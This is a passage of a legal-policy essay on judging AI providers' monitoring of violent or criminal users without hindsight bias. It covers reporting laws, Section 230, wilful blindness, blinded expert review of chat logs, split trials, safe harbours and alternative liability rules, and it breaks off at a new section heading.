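Some laws require a company to act on what it finds without requiring it to look. Under section 2258A of the US federal criminal code, providers must report child sexual abuse material only once they have actual knowledge of it. Since 2024, the largest providers have faced fines of up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report, and up to $1 million for later ones. Congress also specified that providers need not monitor users or search their messages.

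One reason is constitutional. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If Congress ordered companies to search, courts might treat them as the government's agents and throw out evidence the companies found without a warrant. A law ordering AI providers to scan conversations for violent plans could have the same problem.

Under Section 2258A, a provider must report an apparent offence but may choose whether to report facts suggesting that someone is only planning one. This limits the room for hindsight, because a provider does not break the reporting law by misjudging what a user was about to do.

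Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring a company that hosts users' information to promptly tell the authorities if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that have happened, are happening or are "likely to take place". The Act doesn't require companies to search generally for such information, and its preamble says it gives them no legal basis for profiling users to find possible criminals.

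Article 18 doesn't require the threat to be imminent. If a hosting company in Europe read the sort of conversation that OpenAI read in June 2025, it could not defend not reporting it merely by saying the attack seemed months away. It could still argue that an attack did not seem likely.

Grounds for suspicion are also much easier to see afterwards. Article 18 covers only information the company knows about, so a regulator can't fault it for conversations it never saw. But judging whether that information gave rise to a suspicion is as open to hindsight bias as the judgments in the therapist experiments. Since fines under the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, a cautious company will report weak suspicions too. It is also unclear whether a chatbot that stores conversations is a hosting service, because a host normally stores information provided by users, and a chatbot writes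 part of each conversation itself.

### Britain's duty to run a system

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 comes closest to the way American examiners judge banks. Platforms must assess the risk that people will use them for serious crimes, then use proportionate systems and processes to reduce it. The regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes of practice, and a platform that adopts the measures recommended in a code counts as complying. It can choose other measures but must show that they are good enough. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

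A platform that followed the code should be fairly safe from being judged in hindsight, while one that chose its own measures would be less safe. But the codes can be wrong or out of date, so a platform might know that a recommended measure was failing and still have little legal reason to do better.

The Act also requires a platform to use the relevant information "reasonably available" to it when deciding whether a user's post is illegal. What counts as available depends partly on the platform's size and on whether people, software or both made the decision. The Act therefore gives a British tribunal a reason to disregard facts that emerged after the harm and facts that only the police had.

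Parliament designed these duties mainly for search engines and for sites where people see each other's posts. Ofcom explained in 2024 that the duties covered some chatbots, such as those that search the web, but might not cover a chatbot that only talks to one user at a time. In February 2026 the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

### A reward for not looking

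A rule based on actual knowledge can treat a careful company worse than a careless one. In the worked example, the provider's reviewers referred 30 of the 50 future attackers to the police and dismissed ten others. The police averted six attacks. If a competitor with the same users ran no monitoring, all 50 attacks would happen, but the competitor would have no actual knowledge of them because nobody there had read anything the attackers wrote.

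If liability requires actual knowledge, the first provider faces ten claims that its staff read the warning and did nothing, while the competitor, which prevented nothing, faces none. Negligence law would treat them more sensibly, because a plaintiff could argue that the competitor should have monitored, as a reasonable provider would have.

Courts use the doctrine of wilful blindness to try to stop companies from exploiting this. The doctrine treats someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. Under the Supreme Court's definition in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. In that case, a company had copied a French rival's deep fryer and asked a lawyer whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him it was a copy.

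The doctrine of willful blindness works when one fact is nearly certain. It would cover a manager who believed that a particular user was planning a massacre and told staff not to open the conversation. It seldom works when a small risk is spread over many users. A provider that leaves its whole queue of flags unread can be practically sure that some of the flagged users are attackers without believing that any particular one probably is. In *Tiffany*, the Second Circuit said that a company with reason to suspect its users may not look away to avoid learning which sales are fake. But it found that eBay had not done so, and it held that general awareness of fake sales was not enough for liability. The doctrine therefore does little about a company that simply decides not to employ reviewers, which is probably the more common failure.

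Hindsight can also affect the doctrine itself. After an attack, an ordinary decision to save money on reviewers may look like a deliberate choice to avoid learning about illegal use.

### When only the software has noticed

When a provider's classifier flags a conversation that nobody reads, it is unclear whether the provider "knows" what the conversation contains. A company is normally treated as knowing what its employees learn at work, but a classifier is not an employee. In *Vimeo*, the fact that an employee had watched a video didn't prove red-flag knowledge, so an unread flag should prove even less.

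American courts have considered a related question in cases about police searches. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched images in a user's emails to known images of child abuse, and Google reported them without anybody opening them. A detective then opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this was an illegal search because the detective had learned more than Google knew. A year earlier, another federal appeals court had decided the opposite on similar facts, reasoning that a match made the contents almost certain.

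These cases concern the Constitution, not a company's liability, but even with a match to a known file, judges disagreed about how much the company had learned. A flag for violent language is far less certain, because nearly all the users it marks may be harmless.

The better approach is to treat a flag as a reason to investigate, as American regulators do with banks' alerts, and to judge the provider on how soon somebody investigated. That would be harder to apply if the software did more than flag. If an automated system closes an account and records the reason as "planning violence", the company has acted on that conclusion and can hardly deny having reached it. A language model that reviews conversations may also write a paragraph explaining why a user seems dangerous. If that paragraph sat unread for a month before an attack, a jury would probably, and reasonably, give it more weight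 than a score. The jury would still need to know how many similar paragraphs the model had written about harmless people.

### Section 230 and what chatbots write

Congress has once before addressed a legal incentive for online services not to review what their users post. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a defamatory post on its message board, partly because it moderated its boards. An earlier court had excused its competitor CompuServe, which did not review what it carried. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 removed that penalty for moderating. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains that the section prevents courts from holding online services liable as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided.

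Courts have read Section 230 so broadly that it usually protects platforms even when they knew about the illegal use, so courts often never ask whether an ordinary platform should have known. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man lost his case even though he had repeatedly told the company about posts that falsely linked him to jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing. The judges feared that services would stop checking posts if checking exposed them to liability.

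Chatbots are different because the company's own software writes the replies. Section 230's protection covers information from another "information content provider", a term that includes anyone responsible even in part for creating the information. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) notes that the traditional approach assumes users post content and platforms host it. In the Florida State University case, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is itself the content provider, according to *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* (Brown, 2026).

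No court had settled the question by August 2026, when Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) called it an issue of first impression. The nearest rulings involve social media companies that use AI. In 2024, a federal court in California held that X, formerly Twitter, kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. The same court let two suits against Meta go ahead, *Forrest* in 2024 and *Bouck* in March 2026, because Meta's AI tools may have helped create the unlawful advertisements. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that *Bouck* binds no other court and that the judge only assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, also writing for Katten, argue that a neutral AI tool should keep its protection even if the company knows that some advertisers use it unlawfully.

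Courts seem to be moving against the companies, at least early in a case. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as more reluctant to dismiss a suit when plaintiffs allege that AI contributed materially to the unlawful content. In 2026, Massachusetts's highest court ruled unanimously that Section 230 did not protect Meta from claims about its own design choices. *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) criticises that decision.

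Both sides have often avoided the question of whether Section 230 covers AI output. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* reports that OpenAI chose not to invoke Section 230 when a radio host sued it over false statements by ChatGPT. OpenAI won on ordinary defamation law in 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the Georgia court treated the company's extensive efforts to reduce such errors as evidence that it had not been negligent. The judge knew the statement was false but assessed the company by the care it had taken beforehand.

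Plaintiffs describe the chatbot as a defective product. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) recounts a case about a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the negligence and product claims proceed. Rinkerman lists the duty to identify likely misuse among the main questions still in dispute. Other suits may force a ruling. Three teenagers from Tennessee are suing xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok turned their photographs into sexual images, and Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects that case to test the limits of the law.

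Section 230 may not protect OpenAI if the families claim that it should have called the police, even though that claim concerns messages written by the shooter rather than the chatbot. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit let a woman sue a modeling networking site that allegedly knew two rapists were using it to find victims. The court held that Section 230 did not apply because the site could have warned its users without removing or changing anything anyone had posted. Calling the police would not have required OpenAI to change any content either. OpenAI could answer that its reviewers learned about the shooter from her messages, while Internet Brands learned about the rapists from an outside source.

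Some claims don't depend on whether a company should have predicted misuse. In April 2026 a woman asked a California court to keep her former boyfriend off ChatGPT, which she said he had used to harass her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked for the time being, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Because OpenAI now knows about this user and is under a court order to block him, finding it at fault for letting him back in would not require hindsight.

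Providers that rely on Section 230 may also have to wait longer for a final ruling on whether it protects them. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it that protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the digital rights group EFF, called the decision misguided because it exposes services to long and expensive lawsuits. Most large American AI companies are based in the Ninth Circuit's territory. If a trial judge there decides that Section 230 doesn't cover a chatbot, the company will usually have to hand over its internal records, and perhaps face a jury, before an appeals court reviews that decision.

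## What can courts and regulators do to judge a past decision fairly?

If a claim against an AI provider survives the defences that protect online platforms, a jury, judge or regulator still has to decide whether the provider took reasonable care, and will usually know about the harm. Without changing the reasonable-care standard, courts can change what jurors hear and in what order, consult experts who don't know the outcome, or judge the provider by rules written before the harm. Researchers have tested several of these methods on mock jurors, though apparently never in a case about an AI provider.

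### Warning jurors about hindsight

The simplest remedy is to tell jurors about the bias. In a case described in Stetson University's *Im not a doctor but Im here to help* (2025), an emergency room sent a man home with mild symptoms, and he came back with a massive stroke. One of the hospital's experts explained hindsight bias at the trial. The court thought this unnecessary because the average juror already knows that "hindsight is 20/20". But knowing the saying doesn't protect people from the bias. When the judge in the drawbridge trial quoted it to the students, they held the city liable about as often as students who heard no warning.

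Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, suspected that warnings about hindsight bias come too late, when jurors have already built a story that ends in the accident. In the study, 132 Americans recruited online each read a short case about either a prank that caused an old man's heart attack or a speech at a rally, after which supporters killed two politicians. Half of them first read a warning that people overestimate how likely an event was when they know it happened. Those who read the warning put the likelihood of injury at 41.9% on average, against 56.0% for the others.

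Conklin had no group that judged the conduct without knowing about the injury, so nobody can tell whether 41.9% is about right or too low. People who have just read that they tend to guess too high may simply guess lower, and a warning that lowers every juror's guess will help careless defendants as much as careful ones.

A more specific warning may work better. Conklin describes a 2002 study by Peter Clarkson and colleagues in which mock jurors judged an auditor. A plain definition of hindsight bias made no difference, but a longer instruction reduced the bias. It listed things the auditor could not have known at the time, such as a deepening recession, and called it unfair to use them. A judge in an AI case could likewise list what the reviewer didn't know. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, that would include the shooting, the second account, the shooter's hospital stays and the guns that police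 had taken from her home.

Defence lawyers can also warn jurors about hindsight themselves. In Stallard and Worthington's mock trial, knowing the outcome raised findings of negligence from 29% to 57%, but the figure was only 37% among jurors who also heard the defence lawyer say that the plaintiff wanted them to be "Monday-morning quarterbacks". Peters considered this the most promising evidence that an appeal to fairness can work. However, a similar appeal failed in the drawbridge trial, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

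### Other endings and a fixed probability

Having people work out how things might have gone differently has a better record of reducing hindsight bias than warning them about it. Hal Arkes and colleagues (1988) gave neuropsychologists a case history and told some of them which of three diagnoses was correct. When they had to list one piece of evidence for each diagnosis, the effect of knowing the answer shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Jordan Lowe and Philip Reckers (1994) asked members of a jury pool to rate an auditor whose client had gone bankrupt. Some first estimated the chances of outcomes in which the company survived and thought up another such outcome, which removed about two thirds of the bias.

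Explaining too many alternative outcomes can overcorrect for hindsight bias. Peters describes an experiment by Michelle Nario and Nyla Branscombe (1995) in which explaining one alternative outcome eliminated the bias, but explaining several pushed people's estimates below those of people who had never known the actual outcome.

Jurors in an AI case might each write down how a conversation could have ended without violence, for example because the user was drafting a novel or was furious for a week and then calmed down. If the log contains a named victim, a date and a receipt for a rifle, jurors will struggle to write a convincing alternative, so the exercise shouldn't protect a provider that ignored an obvious threat.

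The main obstacle is practical, as Conklin doubts that a court would let a lawyer give jurors a written task. A judge sitting without a jury could do the exercise alone, but it made no difference in a 1997 experiment with practising American state judges. A regulator has more freedom and could require its investigators to complete the exercise before writing their report.

Kneer and Skoczen tested three remedies using their case of the strawberry farmer who skipped flood protection. One group of participants estimated the risk of a flood before learning whether one had happened. A second group read two possible endings and then learned which was real. A third read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The table shows how much a fatal flood raised people's ratings under each remedy, as effect sizes (d).

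| Remedy | Probability of a flood | Farmer's negligence | Punishment she deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.61 | 1.18 |
| Estimating the risk before learning the outcome | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Reading both possible endings | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Expert puts the risk at 5% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

Estimating the risk early helped only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance. With either of the other remedies, the flood no longer had a statistically significant effect on judgments of probability or negligence. The results were similar in a second case about a driver who speeds through a junction.

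Kneer and Skoczen concluded that the expert's figure worked best. But nearly half of the original gap in negligence judgments remained, and an experiment with 169 participants could easily miss an effect of that size. The participants already knew about the deaths when they read the figure, so an expert may help even if jurors already know the outcome.

In an AI case, the expert would have to say how often users who wrote similar things went on to hurt somebody. Nobody in the experiment disputed the 5%, but the two sides in a lawsuit would dispute this figure. In the earlier worked example, the provider's expert could truthfully say that 0.04% of flagged users were attackers, while the families' expert could truthfully say that 2.9% of the users whom reviewers judged serious were. The jury would then have to decide which group this user belonged in, which is the same judgment the reviewer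 had to make.

Kneer and Skoczen also warn that a single expert can sway people strongly. They prefer the older American test for expert evidence, which requires theories that scientists generally accept, to the newer one, which lets the judge decide whether to admit the evidence. Scientists don't seem to have a generally accepted method for predicting violence from chat logs, so under the older test a jury might not hear any numerical estimate of the risk.

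### Deciding about care before hearing about the harm

David Wexler and Robert Schopp proposed in 1989 that juries in malpractice cases should decide whether the defendant was negligent before they hear what happened to the patient. Knowing about the harm can affect jurors' decisions about liability as well as their estimates of risk. In an experiment by Greene and colleagues (2001), cited in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (2021), mock jurors used the severity of an injury to decide liability, although it should have affected only the size of the award.

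Splitting trials between liability and damages seems to help defendants. Alison Smith and Edith Greene (2005) found that mock jurors who heard about a defendant's conduct but not the plaintiff's injuries judged the conduct less negligent. Hans Zeisel and Thomas Callahan (1963) found that defendants in real federal trials in northern Illinois won about a third of ordinary trials and more than half of split trials. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, and a higher success rate for defendants doesn't prove that the verdicts were more accurate.

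Conklin lists several practical objections to split trials. Jurors will guess that somebody got hurt, since there would otherwise be no trial. An injured plaintiff may have to testify about the defendant's conduct in full view of the jury, and some witnesses would have to come to court twice. Plaintiffs' lawyers also object to leaving out part of the story. Stetson University's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* describes two drifting ships that wrecked a bridge in 1959, and a lawyer at a split trial would have to present that case without mentioning the ships.

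A split trial would be easiest in a case the public had never heard of. Suppose somebody used a chatbot to prepare an investment fraud that ruined forty pensioners. Jurors could read the flagged conversations and the reviewer's notes and decide whether the provider had been careless before hearing from the pensioners. This would hardly be possible in the Tumbler Ridge case, because most jurors would recognise it within minutes.

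Christine Jolls, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler (1998) suggested telling jurors what choice the defendant faced, but not which option it took, and asking them which it should have taken. As Peters explains, this works only if either option could have led to the lawsuit. The method might suit a provider's decision about calling the police, because a victim may sue if the provider stays silent, and an innocent user who spent weeks in jail may sue if it calls. Jurors who read the log without knowing which of these people was the plaintiff would have little reason to lean either way.

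In this version, jurors say which choice was best, but negligence law requires only a reasonable one. If eight jurors would have called the police and four would not, both choices may have been reasonable.

### Experts who do not know what happened

Expert witnesses usually know that a case ended badly. In *Bias in Radiology Litigation* (2021), Robinson and Mehta point out that lawyers don't send experts the records of unremarkable patients. The experts also know which side is paying them.

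To address the problem of payment, *Blind Expertise* (Robertson, 2010) proposed having an intermediary choose and pay the expert, who reviews the case without knowing which side asked for the opinion. *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012) tested this idea by showing 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial with two medical experts. In some versions, one of the experts was blinded in this way. Jurors found blinded experts more credible and were more likely to vote for the side those experts testified for.

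That kind of blinding does not reduce hindsight bias, because an expert who doesn't know who is paying can still know that the patient died. The experiment measured whether jurors trusted blinded experts, not whether those experts were right.

In *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010) also hid the outcome. They sent images from six CT studies to radiologists who didn't know what had happened to the patients or that there was a lawsuit. The 31 radiologists disagreed with the conclusions of the four paid experts in the case, according to the Spokane Journal of Business article *Study questions use of paid experts in malpractice cases*. The study covered only one lawsuit, so it can't show how often paid experts are wrong.

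Robinson and Mehta describe three ways to blind a radiologist to the scan in dispute:

- **Hiding it in the daily workload.** The radiologist reads the scan as if it belonged to a current patient.
- **A second reading.** An intermediary mixes the scan with similar ones, and the radiologist interprets them all, knowing that at least one is the subject of a lawsuit.
- **A check on the original report.** The radiologist receives the same kind of mixture together with the original reports, and says whether each report met the professional standard.

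Robinson and Mehta run a company that sells the second and third services. They say that lawyers have used the services in more than 130 lawsuits and that users found the process reliable, but they have a commercial interest in saying so.

### A blinded review of a chat log

This method suits chat logs because, like scans, they are records that someone else can read again. Suppose that in June a provider's reviewer read a flagged conversation, judged it below the threshold for referral, and closed the case. The following February the user killed someone, and the victim's family sued.

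A court could appoint an intermediary to take the log as it stood on that day in June and remove the names. The intermediary would then randomly select 39 other logs that the provider's reviewers closed that month in the same category and whose users are not known to have hurt anyone. Twenty experienced reviewers from outside the company would read all forty, using the written threshold in force in June and spending about as long on each log as the company's staff did. They would then say which users they would have referred to the police.

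The table shows four invented results.

| Reviewers who would refer the disputed user | Average for the other 39 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | The company's reviewer misjudged this log |
| 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Closing the case was an ordinary decision |
| 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 | The log stood out, but competent reviewers disagree about it |
| 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 | The company applied its threshold too loosely to everyone, or the outside reviewers were too cautious |

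If eighteen of the twenty reviewers referred the user, that would be strong evidence for the family, because none of them knew about the killing. If only three did, that would be good evidence against the claim that anyone could have seen it coming. If ten did, a jury could still find the original reviewer careless, but it would be hard to call the decision one that no sensible person would make.

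The test would be somewhat unfair to the provider because the outside reviewers know that a lawsuit concerns at least one of the forty logs, so they will probably read more carefully than someone who has seen hundreds of harmless ones that month. Putting the log into another company's ordinary queue would solve this, but a reviewer who didn't know about the test might call the police about a user who has already died, so someone would have to be ready to intercept the call.

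The reviewers would also apply the company's own threshold, so a provider with a bad threshold could still do very well. The court could ask another twenty reviewers to read the same logs without the threshold and say whether they would call the police. If the first group closed the case and the second group would have called the police, the threshold is probably at fault.

The test also could not settle causation, because it would not show what the police would have done with a referral. It would help little if the software had never flagged the conversation. In that case an engineer could run other detection software from the same period on the log and a large sample of ordinary logs, to see whether it would have caught the user without flagging many more harmless people.

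A blinded review would also intrude on the privacy of the other 39 users, because strangers would read their conversations for somebody else's lawsuit. Removing names may not be enough to hide the identity of someone who has written to a chatbot every day for months.

The review would have to happen before newspapers print a killer's messages, because reviewers will recognise them afterwards. The court is about to release passages from the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations, so it may soon be too late for a blind review in that case.

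A regulator that can't arrange a blinded review can still control the order in which its investigators read the evidence. Two proposals for medical cases also set an order for the review. Under the framework in *Beyond Individual Fault*, assessors of obstetric care reconstruct what the staff knew, how uncertain it was and what else they could reasonably have done before considering whether anyone fell short. *Contextual diagnostic framework for evaluating histopathology grey zones* has experts first consider a disputed tissue diagnosis in its original context. An investigator of an AI provider could read the log up to the date of the decision, record a finding, and only then open the rest of the file. This resembles estimating the risk before learning the outcome, which helped only a little in Kneer and Skoczen's flood case. The investigator may also already know the outcome from the news.

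### Four doctrines that guard against hindsight

Judges have long known about hindsight, and in several areas of law they have made rules against it.

In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts must judge police force from the perspective of a reasonable officer at the time, not with "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed orange juice, had hurried out of a North Carolina shop in 1984 because the queue was too long. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was in. Officers handcuffed and injured him before they learned that nothing had happened at the shop.

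That sentence tells jurors whose viewpoint to take, but not how to forget what they know. Conklin cites a 2006 study in which people judged a police shooting less justified if they had learned that the suspect had no gun, which the officer couldn't have known.

The Court was lenient partly because police officers often have to decide in a split second. A reviewer with a flagged log usually has more time and can ask a colleague. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Court added that judges must consider the events leading up to the use of force as well as the moment of danger. By the same reasoning, a provider whose staff could see four months of messages shouldn't be able to limit a court to the one message its software flagged.

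**Securities fraud.** In *Denny v. Barber* (1978), a Chase Manhattan shareholder accused the bank of hiding its problems. Much of his complaint alleged that the bank's earlier reports should have contained bad news that appeared in later ones. Judge Henry Friendly of the Second Circuit called this "fraud by hindsight" and ruled against him. Investors have to point to facts showing that the company knew, or recklessly ignored, the truth when it made its statements.

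A similar rule for AI cases would require victims to base their complaints on facts from before the harm. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could probably meet it, since they allege that investigators recommended calling the police. The widow suing over the Florida State University shooting might not be able to if nobody at OpenAI had read the gunman's conversations.

But victims need the provider's records to find such facts, so the rule would most benefit companies that disclose little. American securities law has this problem. Since 1995, investors have generally had to wait for documents until a judge decides whether their complaint is good enough. A court in an AI case could avoid the problem by ordering early disclosure of the review notes on the account in question. Mitu Gulati, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Donald Langevoort studied how judges used Friendly's phrase and concluded in 2004 that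 it had become mainly a way to dismiss cases that looked weak and did little to correct for hindsight.

Under the business judgment rule, courts don't hold directors liable for a decision that turned out badly if they made it in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest. Judges want directors to take risks that may benefit shareholders.

Delaware's supreme court applied similar reasoning to missed warnings in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions, and shareholders sued the directors. The directors won because the bank had a reasonable reporting system and they had seen no red flags. The case for giving AI providers the same protection is weaker, because shareholders choose to invest and share in the profits from successful risks, while the people a user attacks did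 not agree to take the risk. Peters reports that Hal Arkes and Cindy Schipani considered a similar good-faith rule for doctors but recommended split trials instead.

An invention can be patented only if it would not have been obvious to a skilled person when the inventor made it, but everyone who judges this has already seen the invention. Gregory Mandel (2006) gave mock jurors a technical problem and asked whether a solution would have been obvious. In one scenario, about a quarter of those who hadn't seen the inventor's solution said it would have been, compared with about three quarters of those who had. Telling jurors to avoid hindsight and disregard the solution did not remove the effect.

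Besides giving jury instructions, patent courts look at what other people did at the time, such as whether competitors had tried and failed to solve the problem. In an AI case, the equivalent would be evidence of how other providers' reviewers handled similar conversations that year. A guard against hindsight can also be too strong. The specialist appeals court for patents used to demand proof that something had prompted inventors to combine known ideas. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected its rigid use of that test, partly because that rigidity kept jurors from using common sense.

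### Rules written before the harm

Rachlinski, whose work Peters reviews, was most hopeful about judging defendants by norms that existed beforehand, such as the customs of their trade. Jurors can then use documents to check whether the provider did what careful companies were doing at the time.

American courts generally defer to custom only when judging doctors and other professionals. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Hand, who later wrote *Carroll Towing*, held the tugs at fault anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged".

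Industry custom would be a poor guide to misuse monitoring. Rachlinski accepts that customs may be inadequate when a company can't easily bargain with the people it endangers, and a murder victim has usually never dealt with the provider. The company pays its reviewers' wages, but strangers are harmed when it misses an attacker. Companies also publish so little about their referral decisions that an outsider could hardly find out what the custom is.

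A provider can instead write down its own threshold, have reviewers record their reasons for each decision, and let an independent auditor read a sample of closed cases, much as examiners do at American banks. The record has to contain facts, because a jury can't use a note that only reads "Below threshold, closed." If the note reads "describes shooting classmates, no date or place, says it is for a story, no mention of weapons," the jury can check whether the user had mentioned a rifle two days earlier. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, notes like this could show whether investigators recommended a referral and who turned it down.

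A safe harbour legally protects a company that met a set standard. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches if they followed a written security programme based on a recognised framework. Britain's codes of practice for online platforms work in a similar way. A safe harbour for misuse monitoring might require an approved flagging threshold, enough reviewers to read flags within a set time, written reasons for their decisions and a yearly audit.

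Schopp and Wexler (1989) explain in *Shooting yourself in the foot with due care* that courts can treat compliance with a professional guideline as conclusive proof of due care, or only presume due care and let the plaintiff rebut it. The Supreme Court chose a presumption in *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982), a case about the care of people in state institutions. Under that ruling, a professional's decision is presumed valid unless it departs substantially from accepted professional judgment.

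Schopp and Wexler also show how fixed standards can backfire. They imagine a patient who tells his therapist that he has bought brass knuckles and will use them on a man at his local bar. The therapist thinks she can calm him down and persuade him to leave the weapon at home, but she expects that warning the man would end the therapy. Since a warning would protect her from a lawsuit, she has a reason to give it even if it makes violence more likely. A provider's reviewer could face the same choice if a safe harbour required a referral whenever a user mentioned a weapon, even if ending the chat or suggesting a crisis line seemed safer.

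Therapists can also avoid the duty by discouraging patients from talking about violence. A provider could similarly make its classifier less sensitive, so that it produces fewer flags for the rule to cover. Schopp and Wexler give a real example of such avoidance. After a court ruled that patients in state institutions must receive the minimum wage for maintenance work, several states ended all patient work programmes, including those that may have helped patients recover.

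### When the provider chose the threshold

The most serious objection to safe harbours is that a provider could set a lax threshold, follow it and escape liability. The company in the worked example that set its threshold at a 10% chance of violence could keep perfect records while wrongly dismissing users. A safe harbour that required only consistency would protect that company and encourage its competitors to raise their thresholds too.

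A regulator or standards body could approve the threshold instead of the provider, which would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. But it would need to know how many flagged users turn out to be dangerous, and for now it would have to get that information from the providers. A regulator should therefore refuse to approve any threshold until the provider has handed over its figures for flags, dismissals and referrals. Professional bodies have a conflict of interest too, because, as Schopp and Wexler warn, they may write guidelines to protect their members from lawsuits.

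Courts could also review the threshold as a policy for all the users it applied to. They would ask how many more people the provider would have reported to the police in a year under a lower threshold, how many of those people were probably harmless, and how many attacks the police might have stopped. Jurors would still know about the killing, but they would have to weigh it against the effects of a lower threshold on innocent people, which a trial about one user's messages gives them little reason to consider.

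Courts could also presume that a compliant provider acted reasonably, and let plaintiffs rebut this with evidence from before the harm. Such evidence would include a staff member's warning that the threshold was missing obvious threats, or a decision to raise the threshold because the queue had grown too long. This rule would give companies less certainty than full immunity, and might discourage staff from putting warnings in writing. A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring providers to keep records of internal objections and show them to the auditor.

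The protection should probably cover only what an outsider has checked. A provider that applied an independently approved threshold to a user would have a presumption in its favour on both the threshold and the decision. If the provider wrote its own threshold, the presumption would cover only the decision, and only if its notes showed that it had followed the threshold. The Tumbler Ridge families could then still argue that OpenAI was wrong to require an imminent threat in June 2025, and OpenAI would have to defend that requirement with evidence about its other users.

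## Would a rule other than ordinary negligence avoid the problem?

Blinded reviews and safe harbours can make a negligence judgment fairer, but somebody still has to decide whether the provider took reasonable care. Courts or legislatures could change that question by excusing providers from any duty to strangers, limiting the duty to cases where staff had reviewed the user, requiring providers to report threats, or imposing strict liability, which makes a provider pay for harm however careful it was.

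The hypothetical provider from the base-rate example shows how these rules differ. It had 50 future attackers among its users. Its software missed ten, its reviewers dismissed ten more, and it referred the other 30 to the police, who stopped six of them, leaving 44 attacks. The table shows how each rule would apply to those 44 attacks if the provider behaved the same way under all of them.

| Rule | Attacks where somebody judges the provider's care | Attacks the provider may have to pay for | Who bears most of the cost of mistakes |
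|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | 20 | Up to 20 | Victims and the provider |
| No duty to strangers | 0 | 0 | Victims |
| Duty only after a flag and a human review | 10 | Up to 10 | Victims of users whom nobody reviewed |
| Compulsory reporting | 10 | Fines for up to 10 | Reported users and the police |
| Strict liability | 0 | Up to 44 | The provider and its customers |

Under ordinary negligence, the disputed attacks are the ten by users the software missed and the ten by users reviewers dismissed. The other 24 are hard to blame on the monitoring, because the provider had reported the attackers. In reality a provider would change its behaviour to suit the rule, which explains much of the disagreement about which rule is best.

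### No duty to strangers

OpenAI is asking for a no-duty rule in the Tumbler Ridge cases. Under that rule, a jury would not decide whether the company took reasonable care, so hindsight would have little chance to affect the result. California judges consider whether harm was foreseeable when they decide if a duty exists, but they do so for a whole category of cases, not for one user.

Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts have often protected ordinary commerce by declining to find a duty. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that their customers hold driving licences. Courts may also refuse to find a duty when the threat of liability would do too much damage to the community.

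Checking a licence takes a minute and gives a clear answer. Judging from a chat log whether someone will kill is much harder, and a provider would have to do it for far more people. Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, points out in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026) that a therapist can treat only so many patients, while AI companies hold private information about millions of people. Lior worries that an overly broad duty would push companies into surveillance and that governments could collect and misuse what the companies found.

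Ramakrishnan still calls it indefensible to exempt developers from all liability for misuse. In one of the article's examples, a user kills himself with information from a model. The developer had not installed readily available monitoring that would have picked up strong signs of his distress. Ramakrishnan would let judges set a high bar before such a case reaches a jury, but would not rule it out.

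Under a no-duty rule, a provider that reads a threat and dismisses it is no more liable than one that reads nothing. This is an improvement on the knowledge-based rules for online platforms, which can expose a provider to liability because it monitored. But monitoring doesn't reduce a provider's liability under a no-duty rule either, so only conscience, regulators and fear of bad publicity would keep it paying reviewers.

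Victims would bear almost all the harm from the provider's mistakes. Suing the attacker instead would seldom compensate them, since many attackers die or go to prison without money. The rule is hardest to defend when staff read an explicit plan to kill a named person and ignored it, because the provider's carelessness is then clear without hindsight.

### A duty that begins with a review

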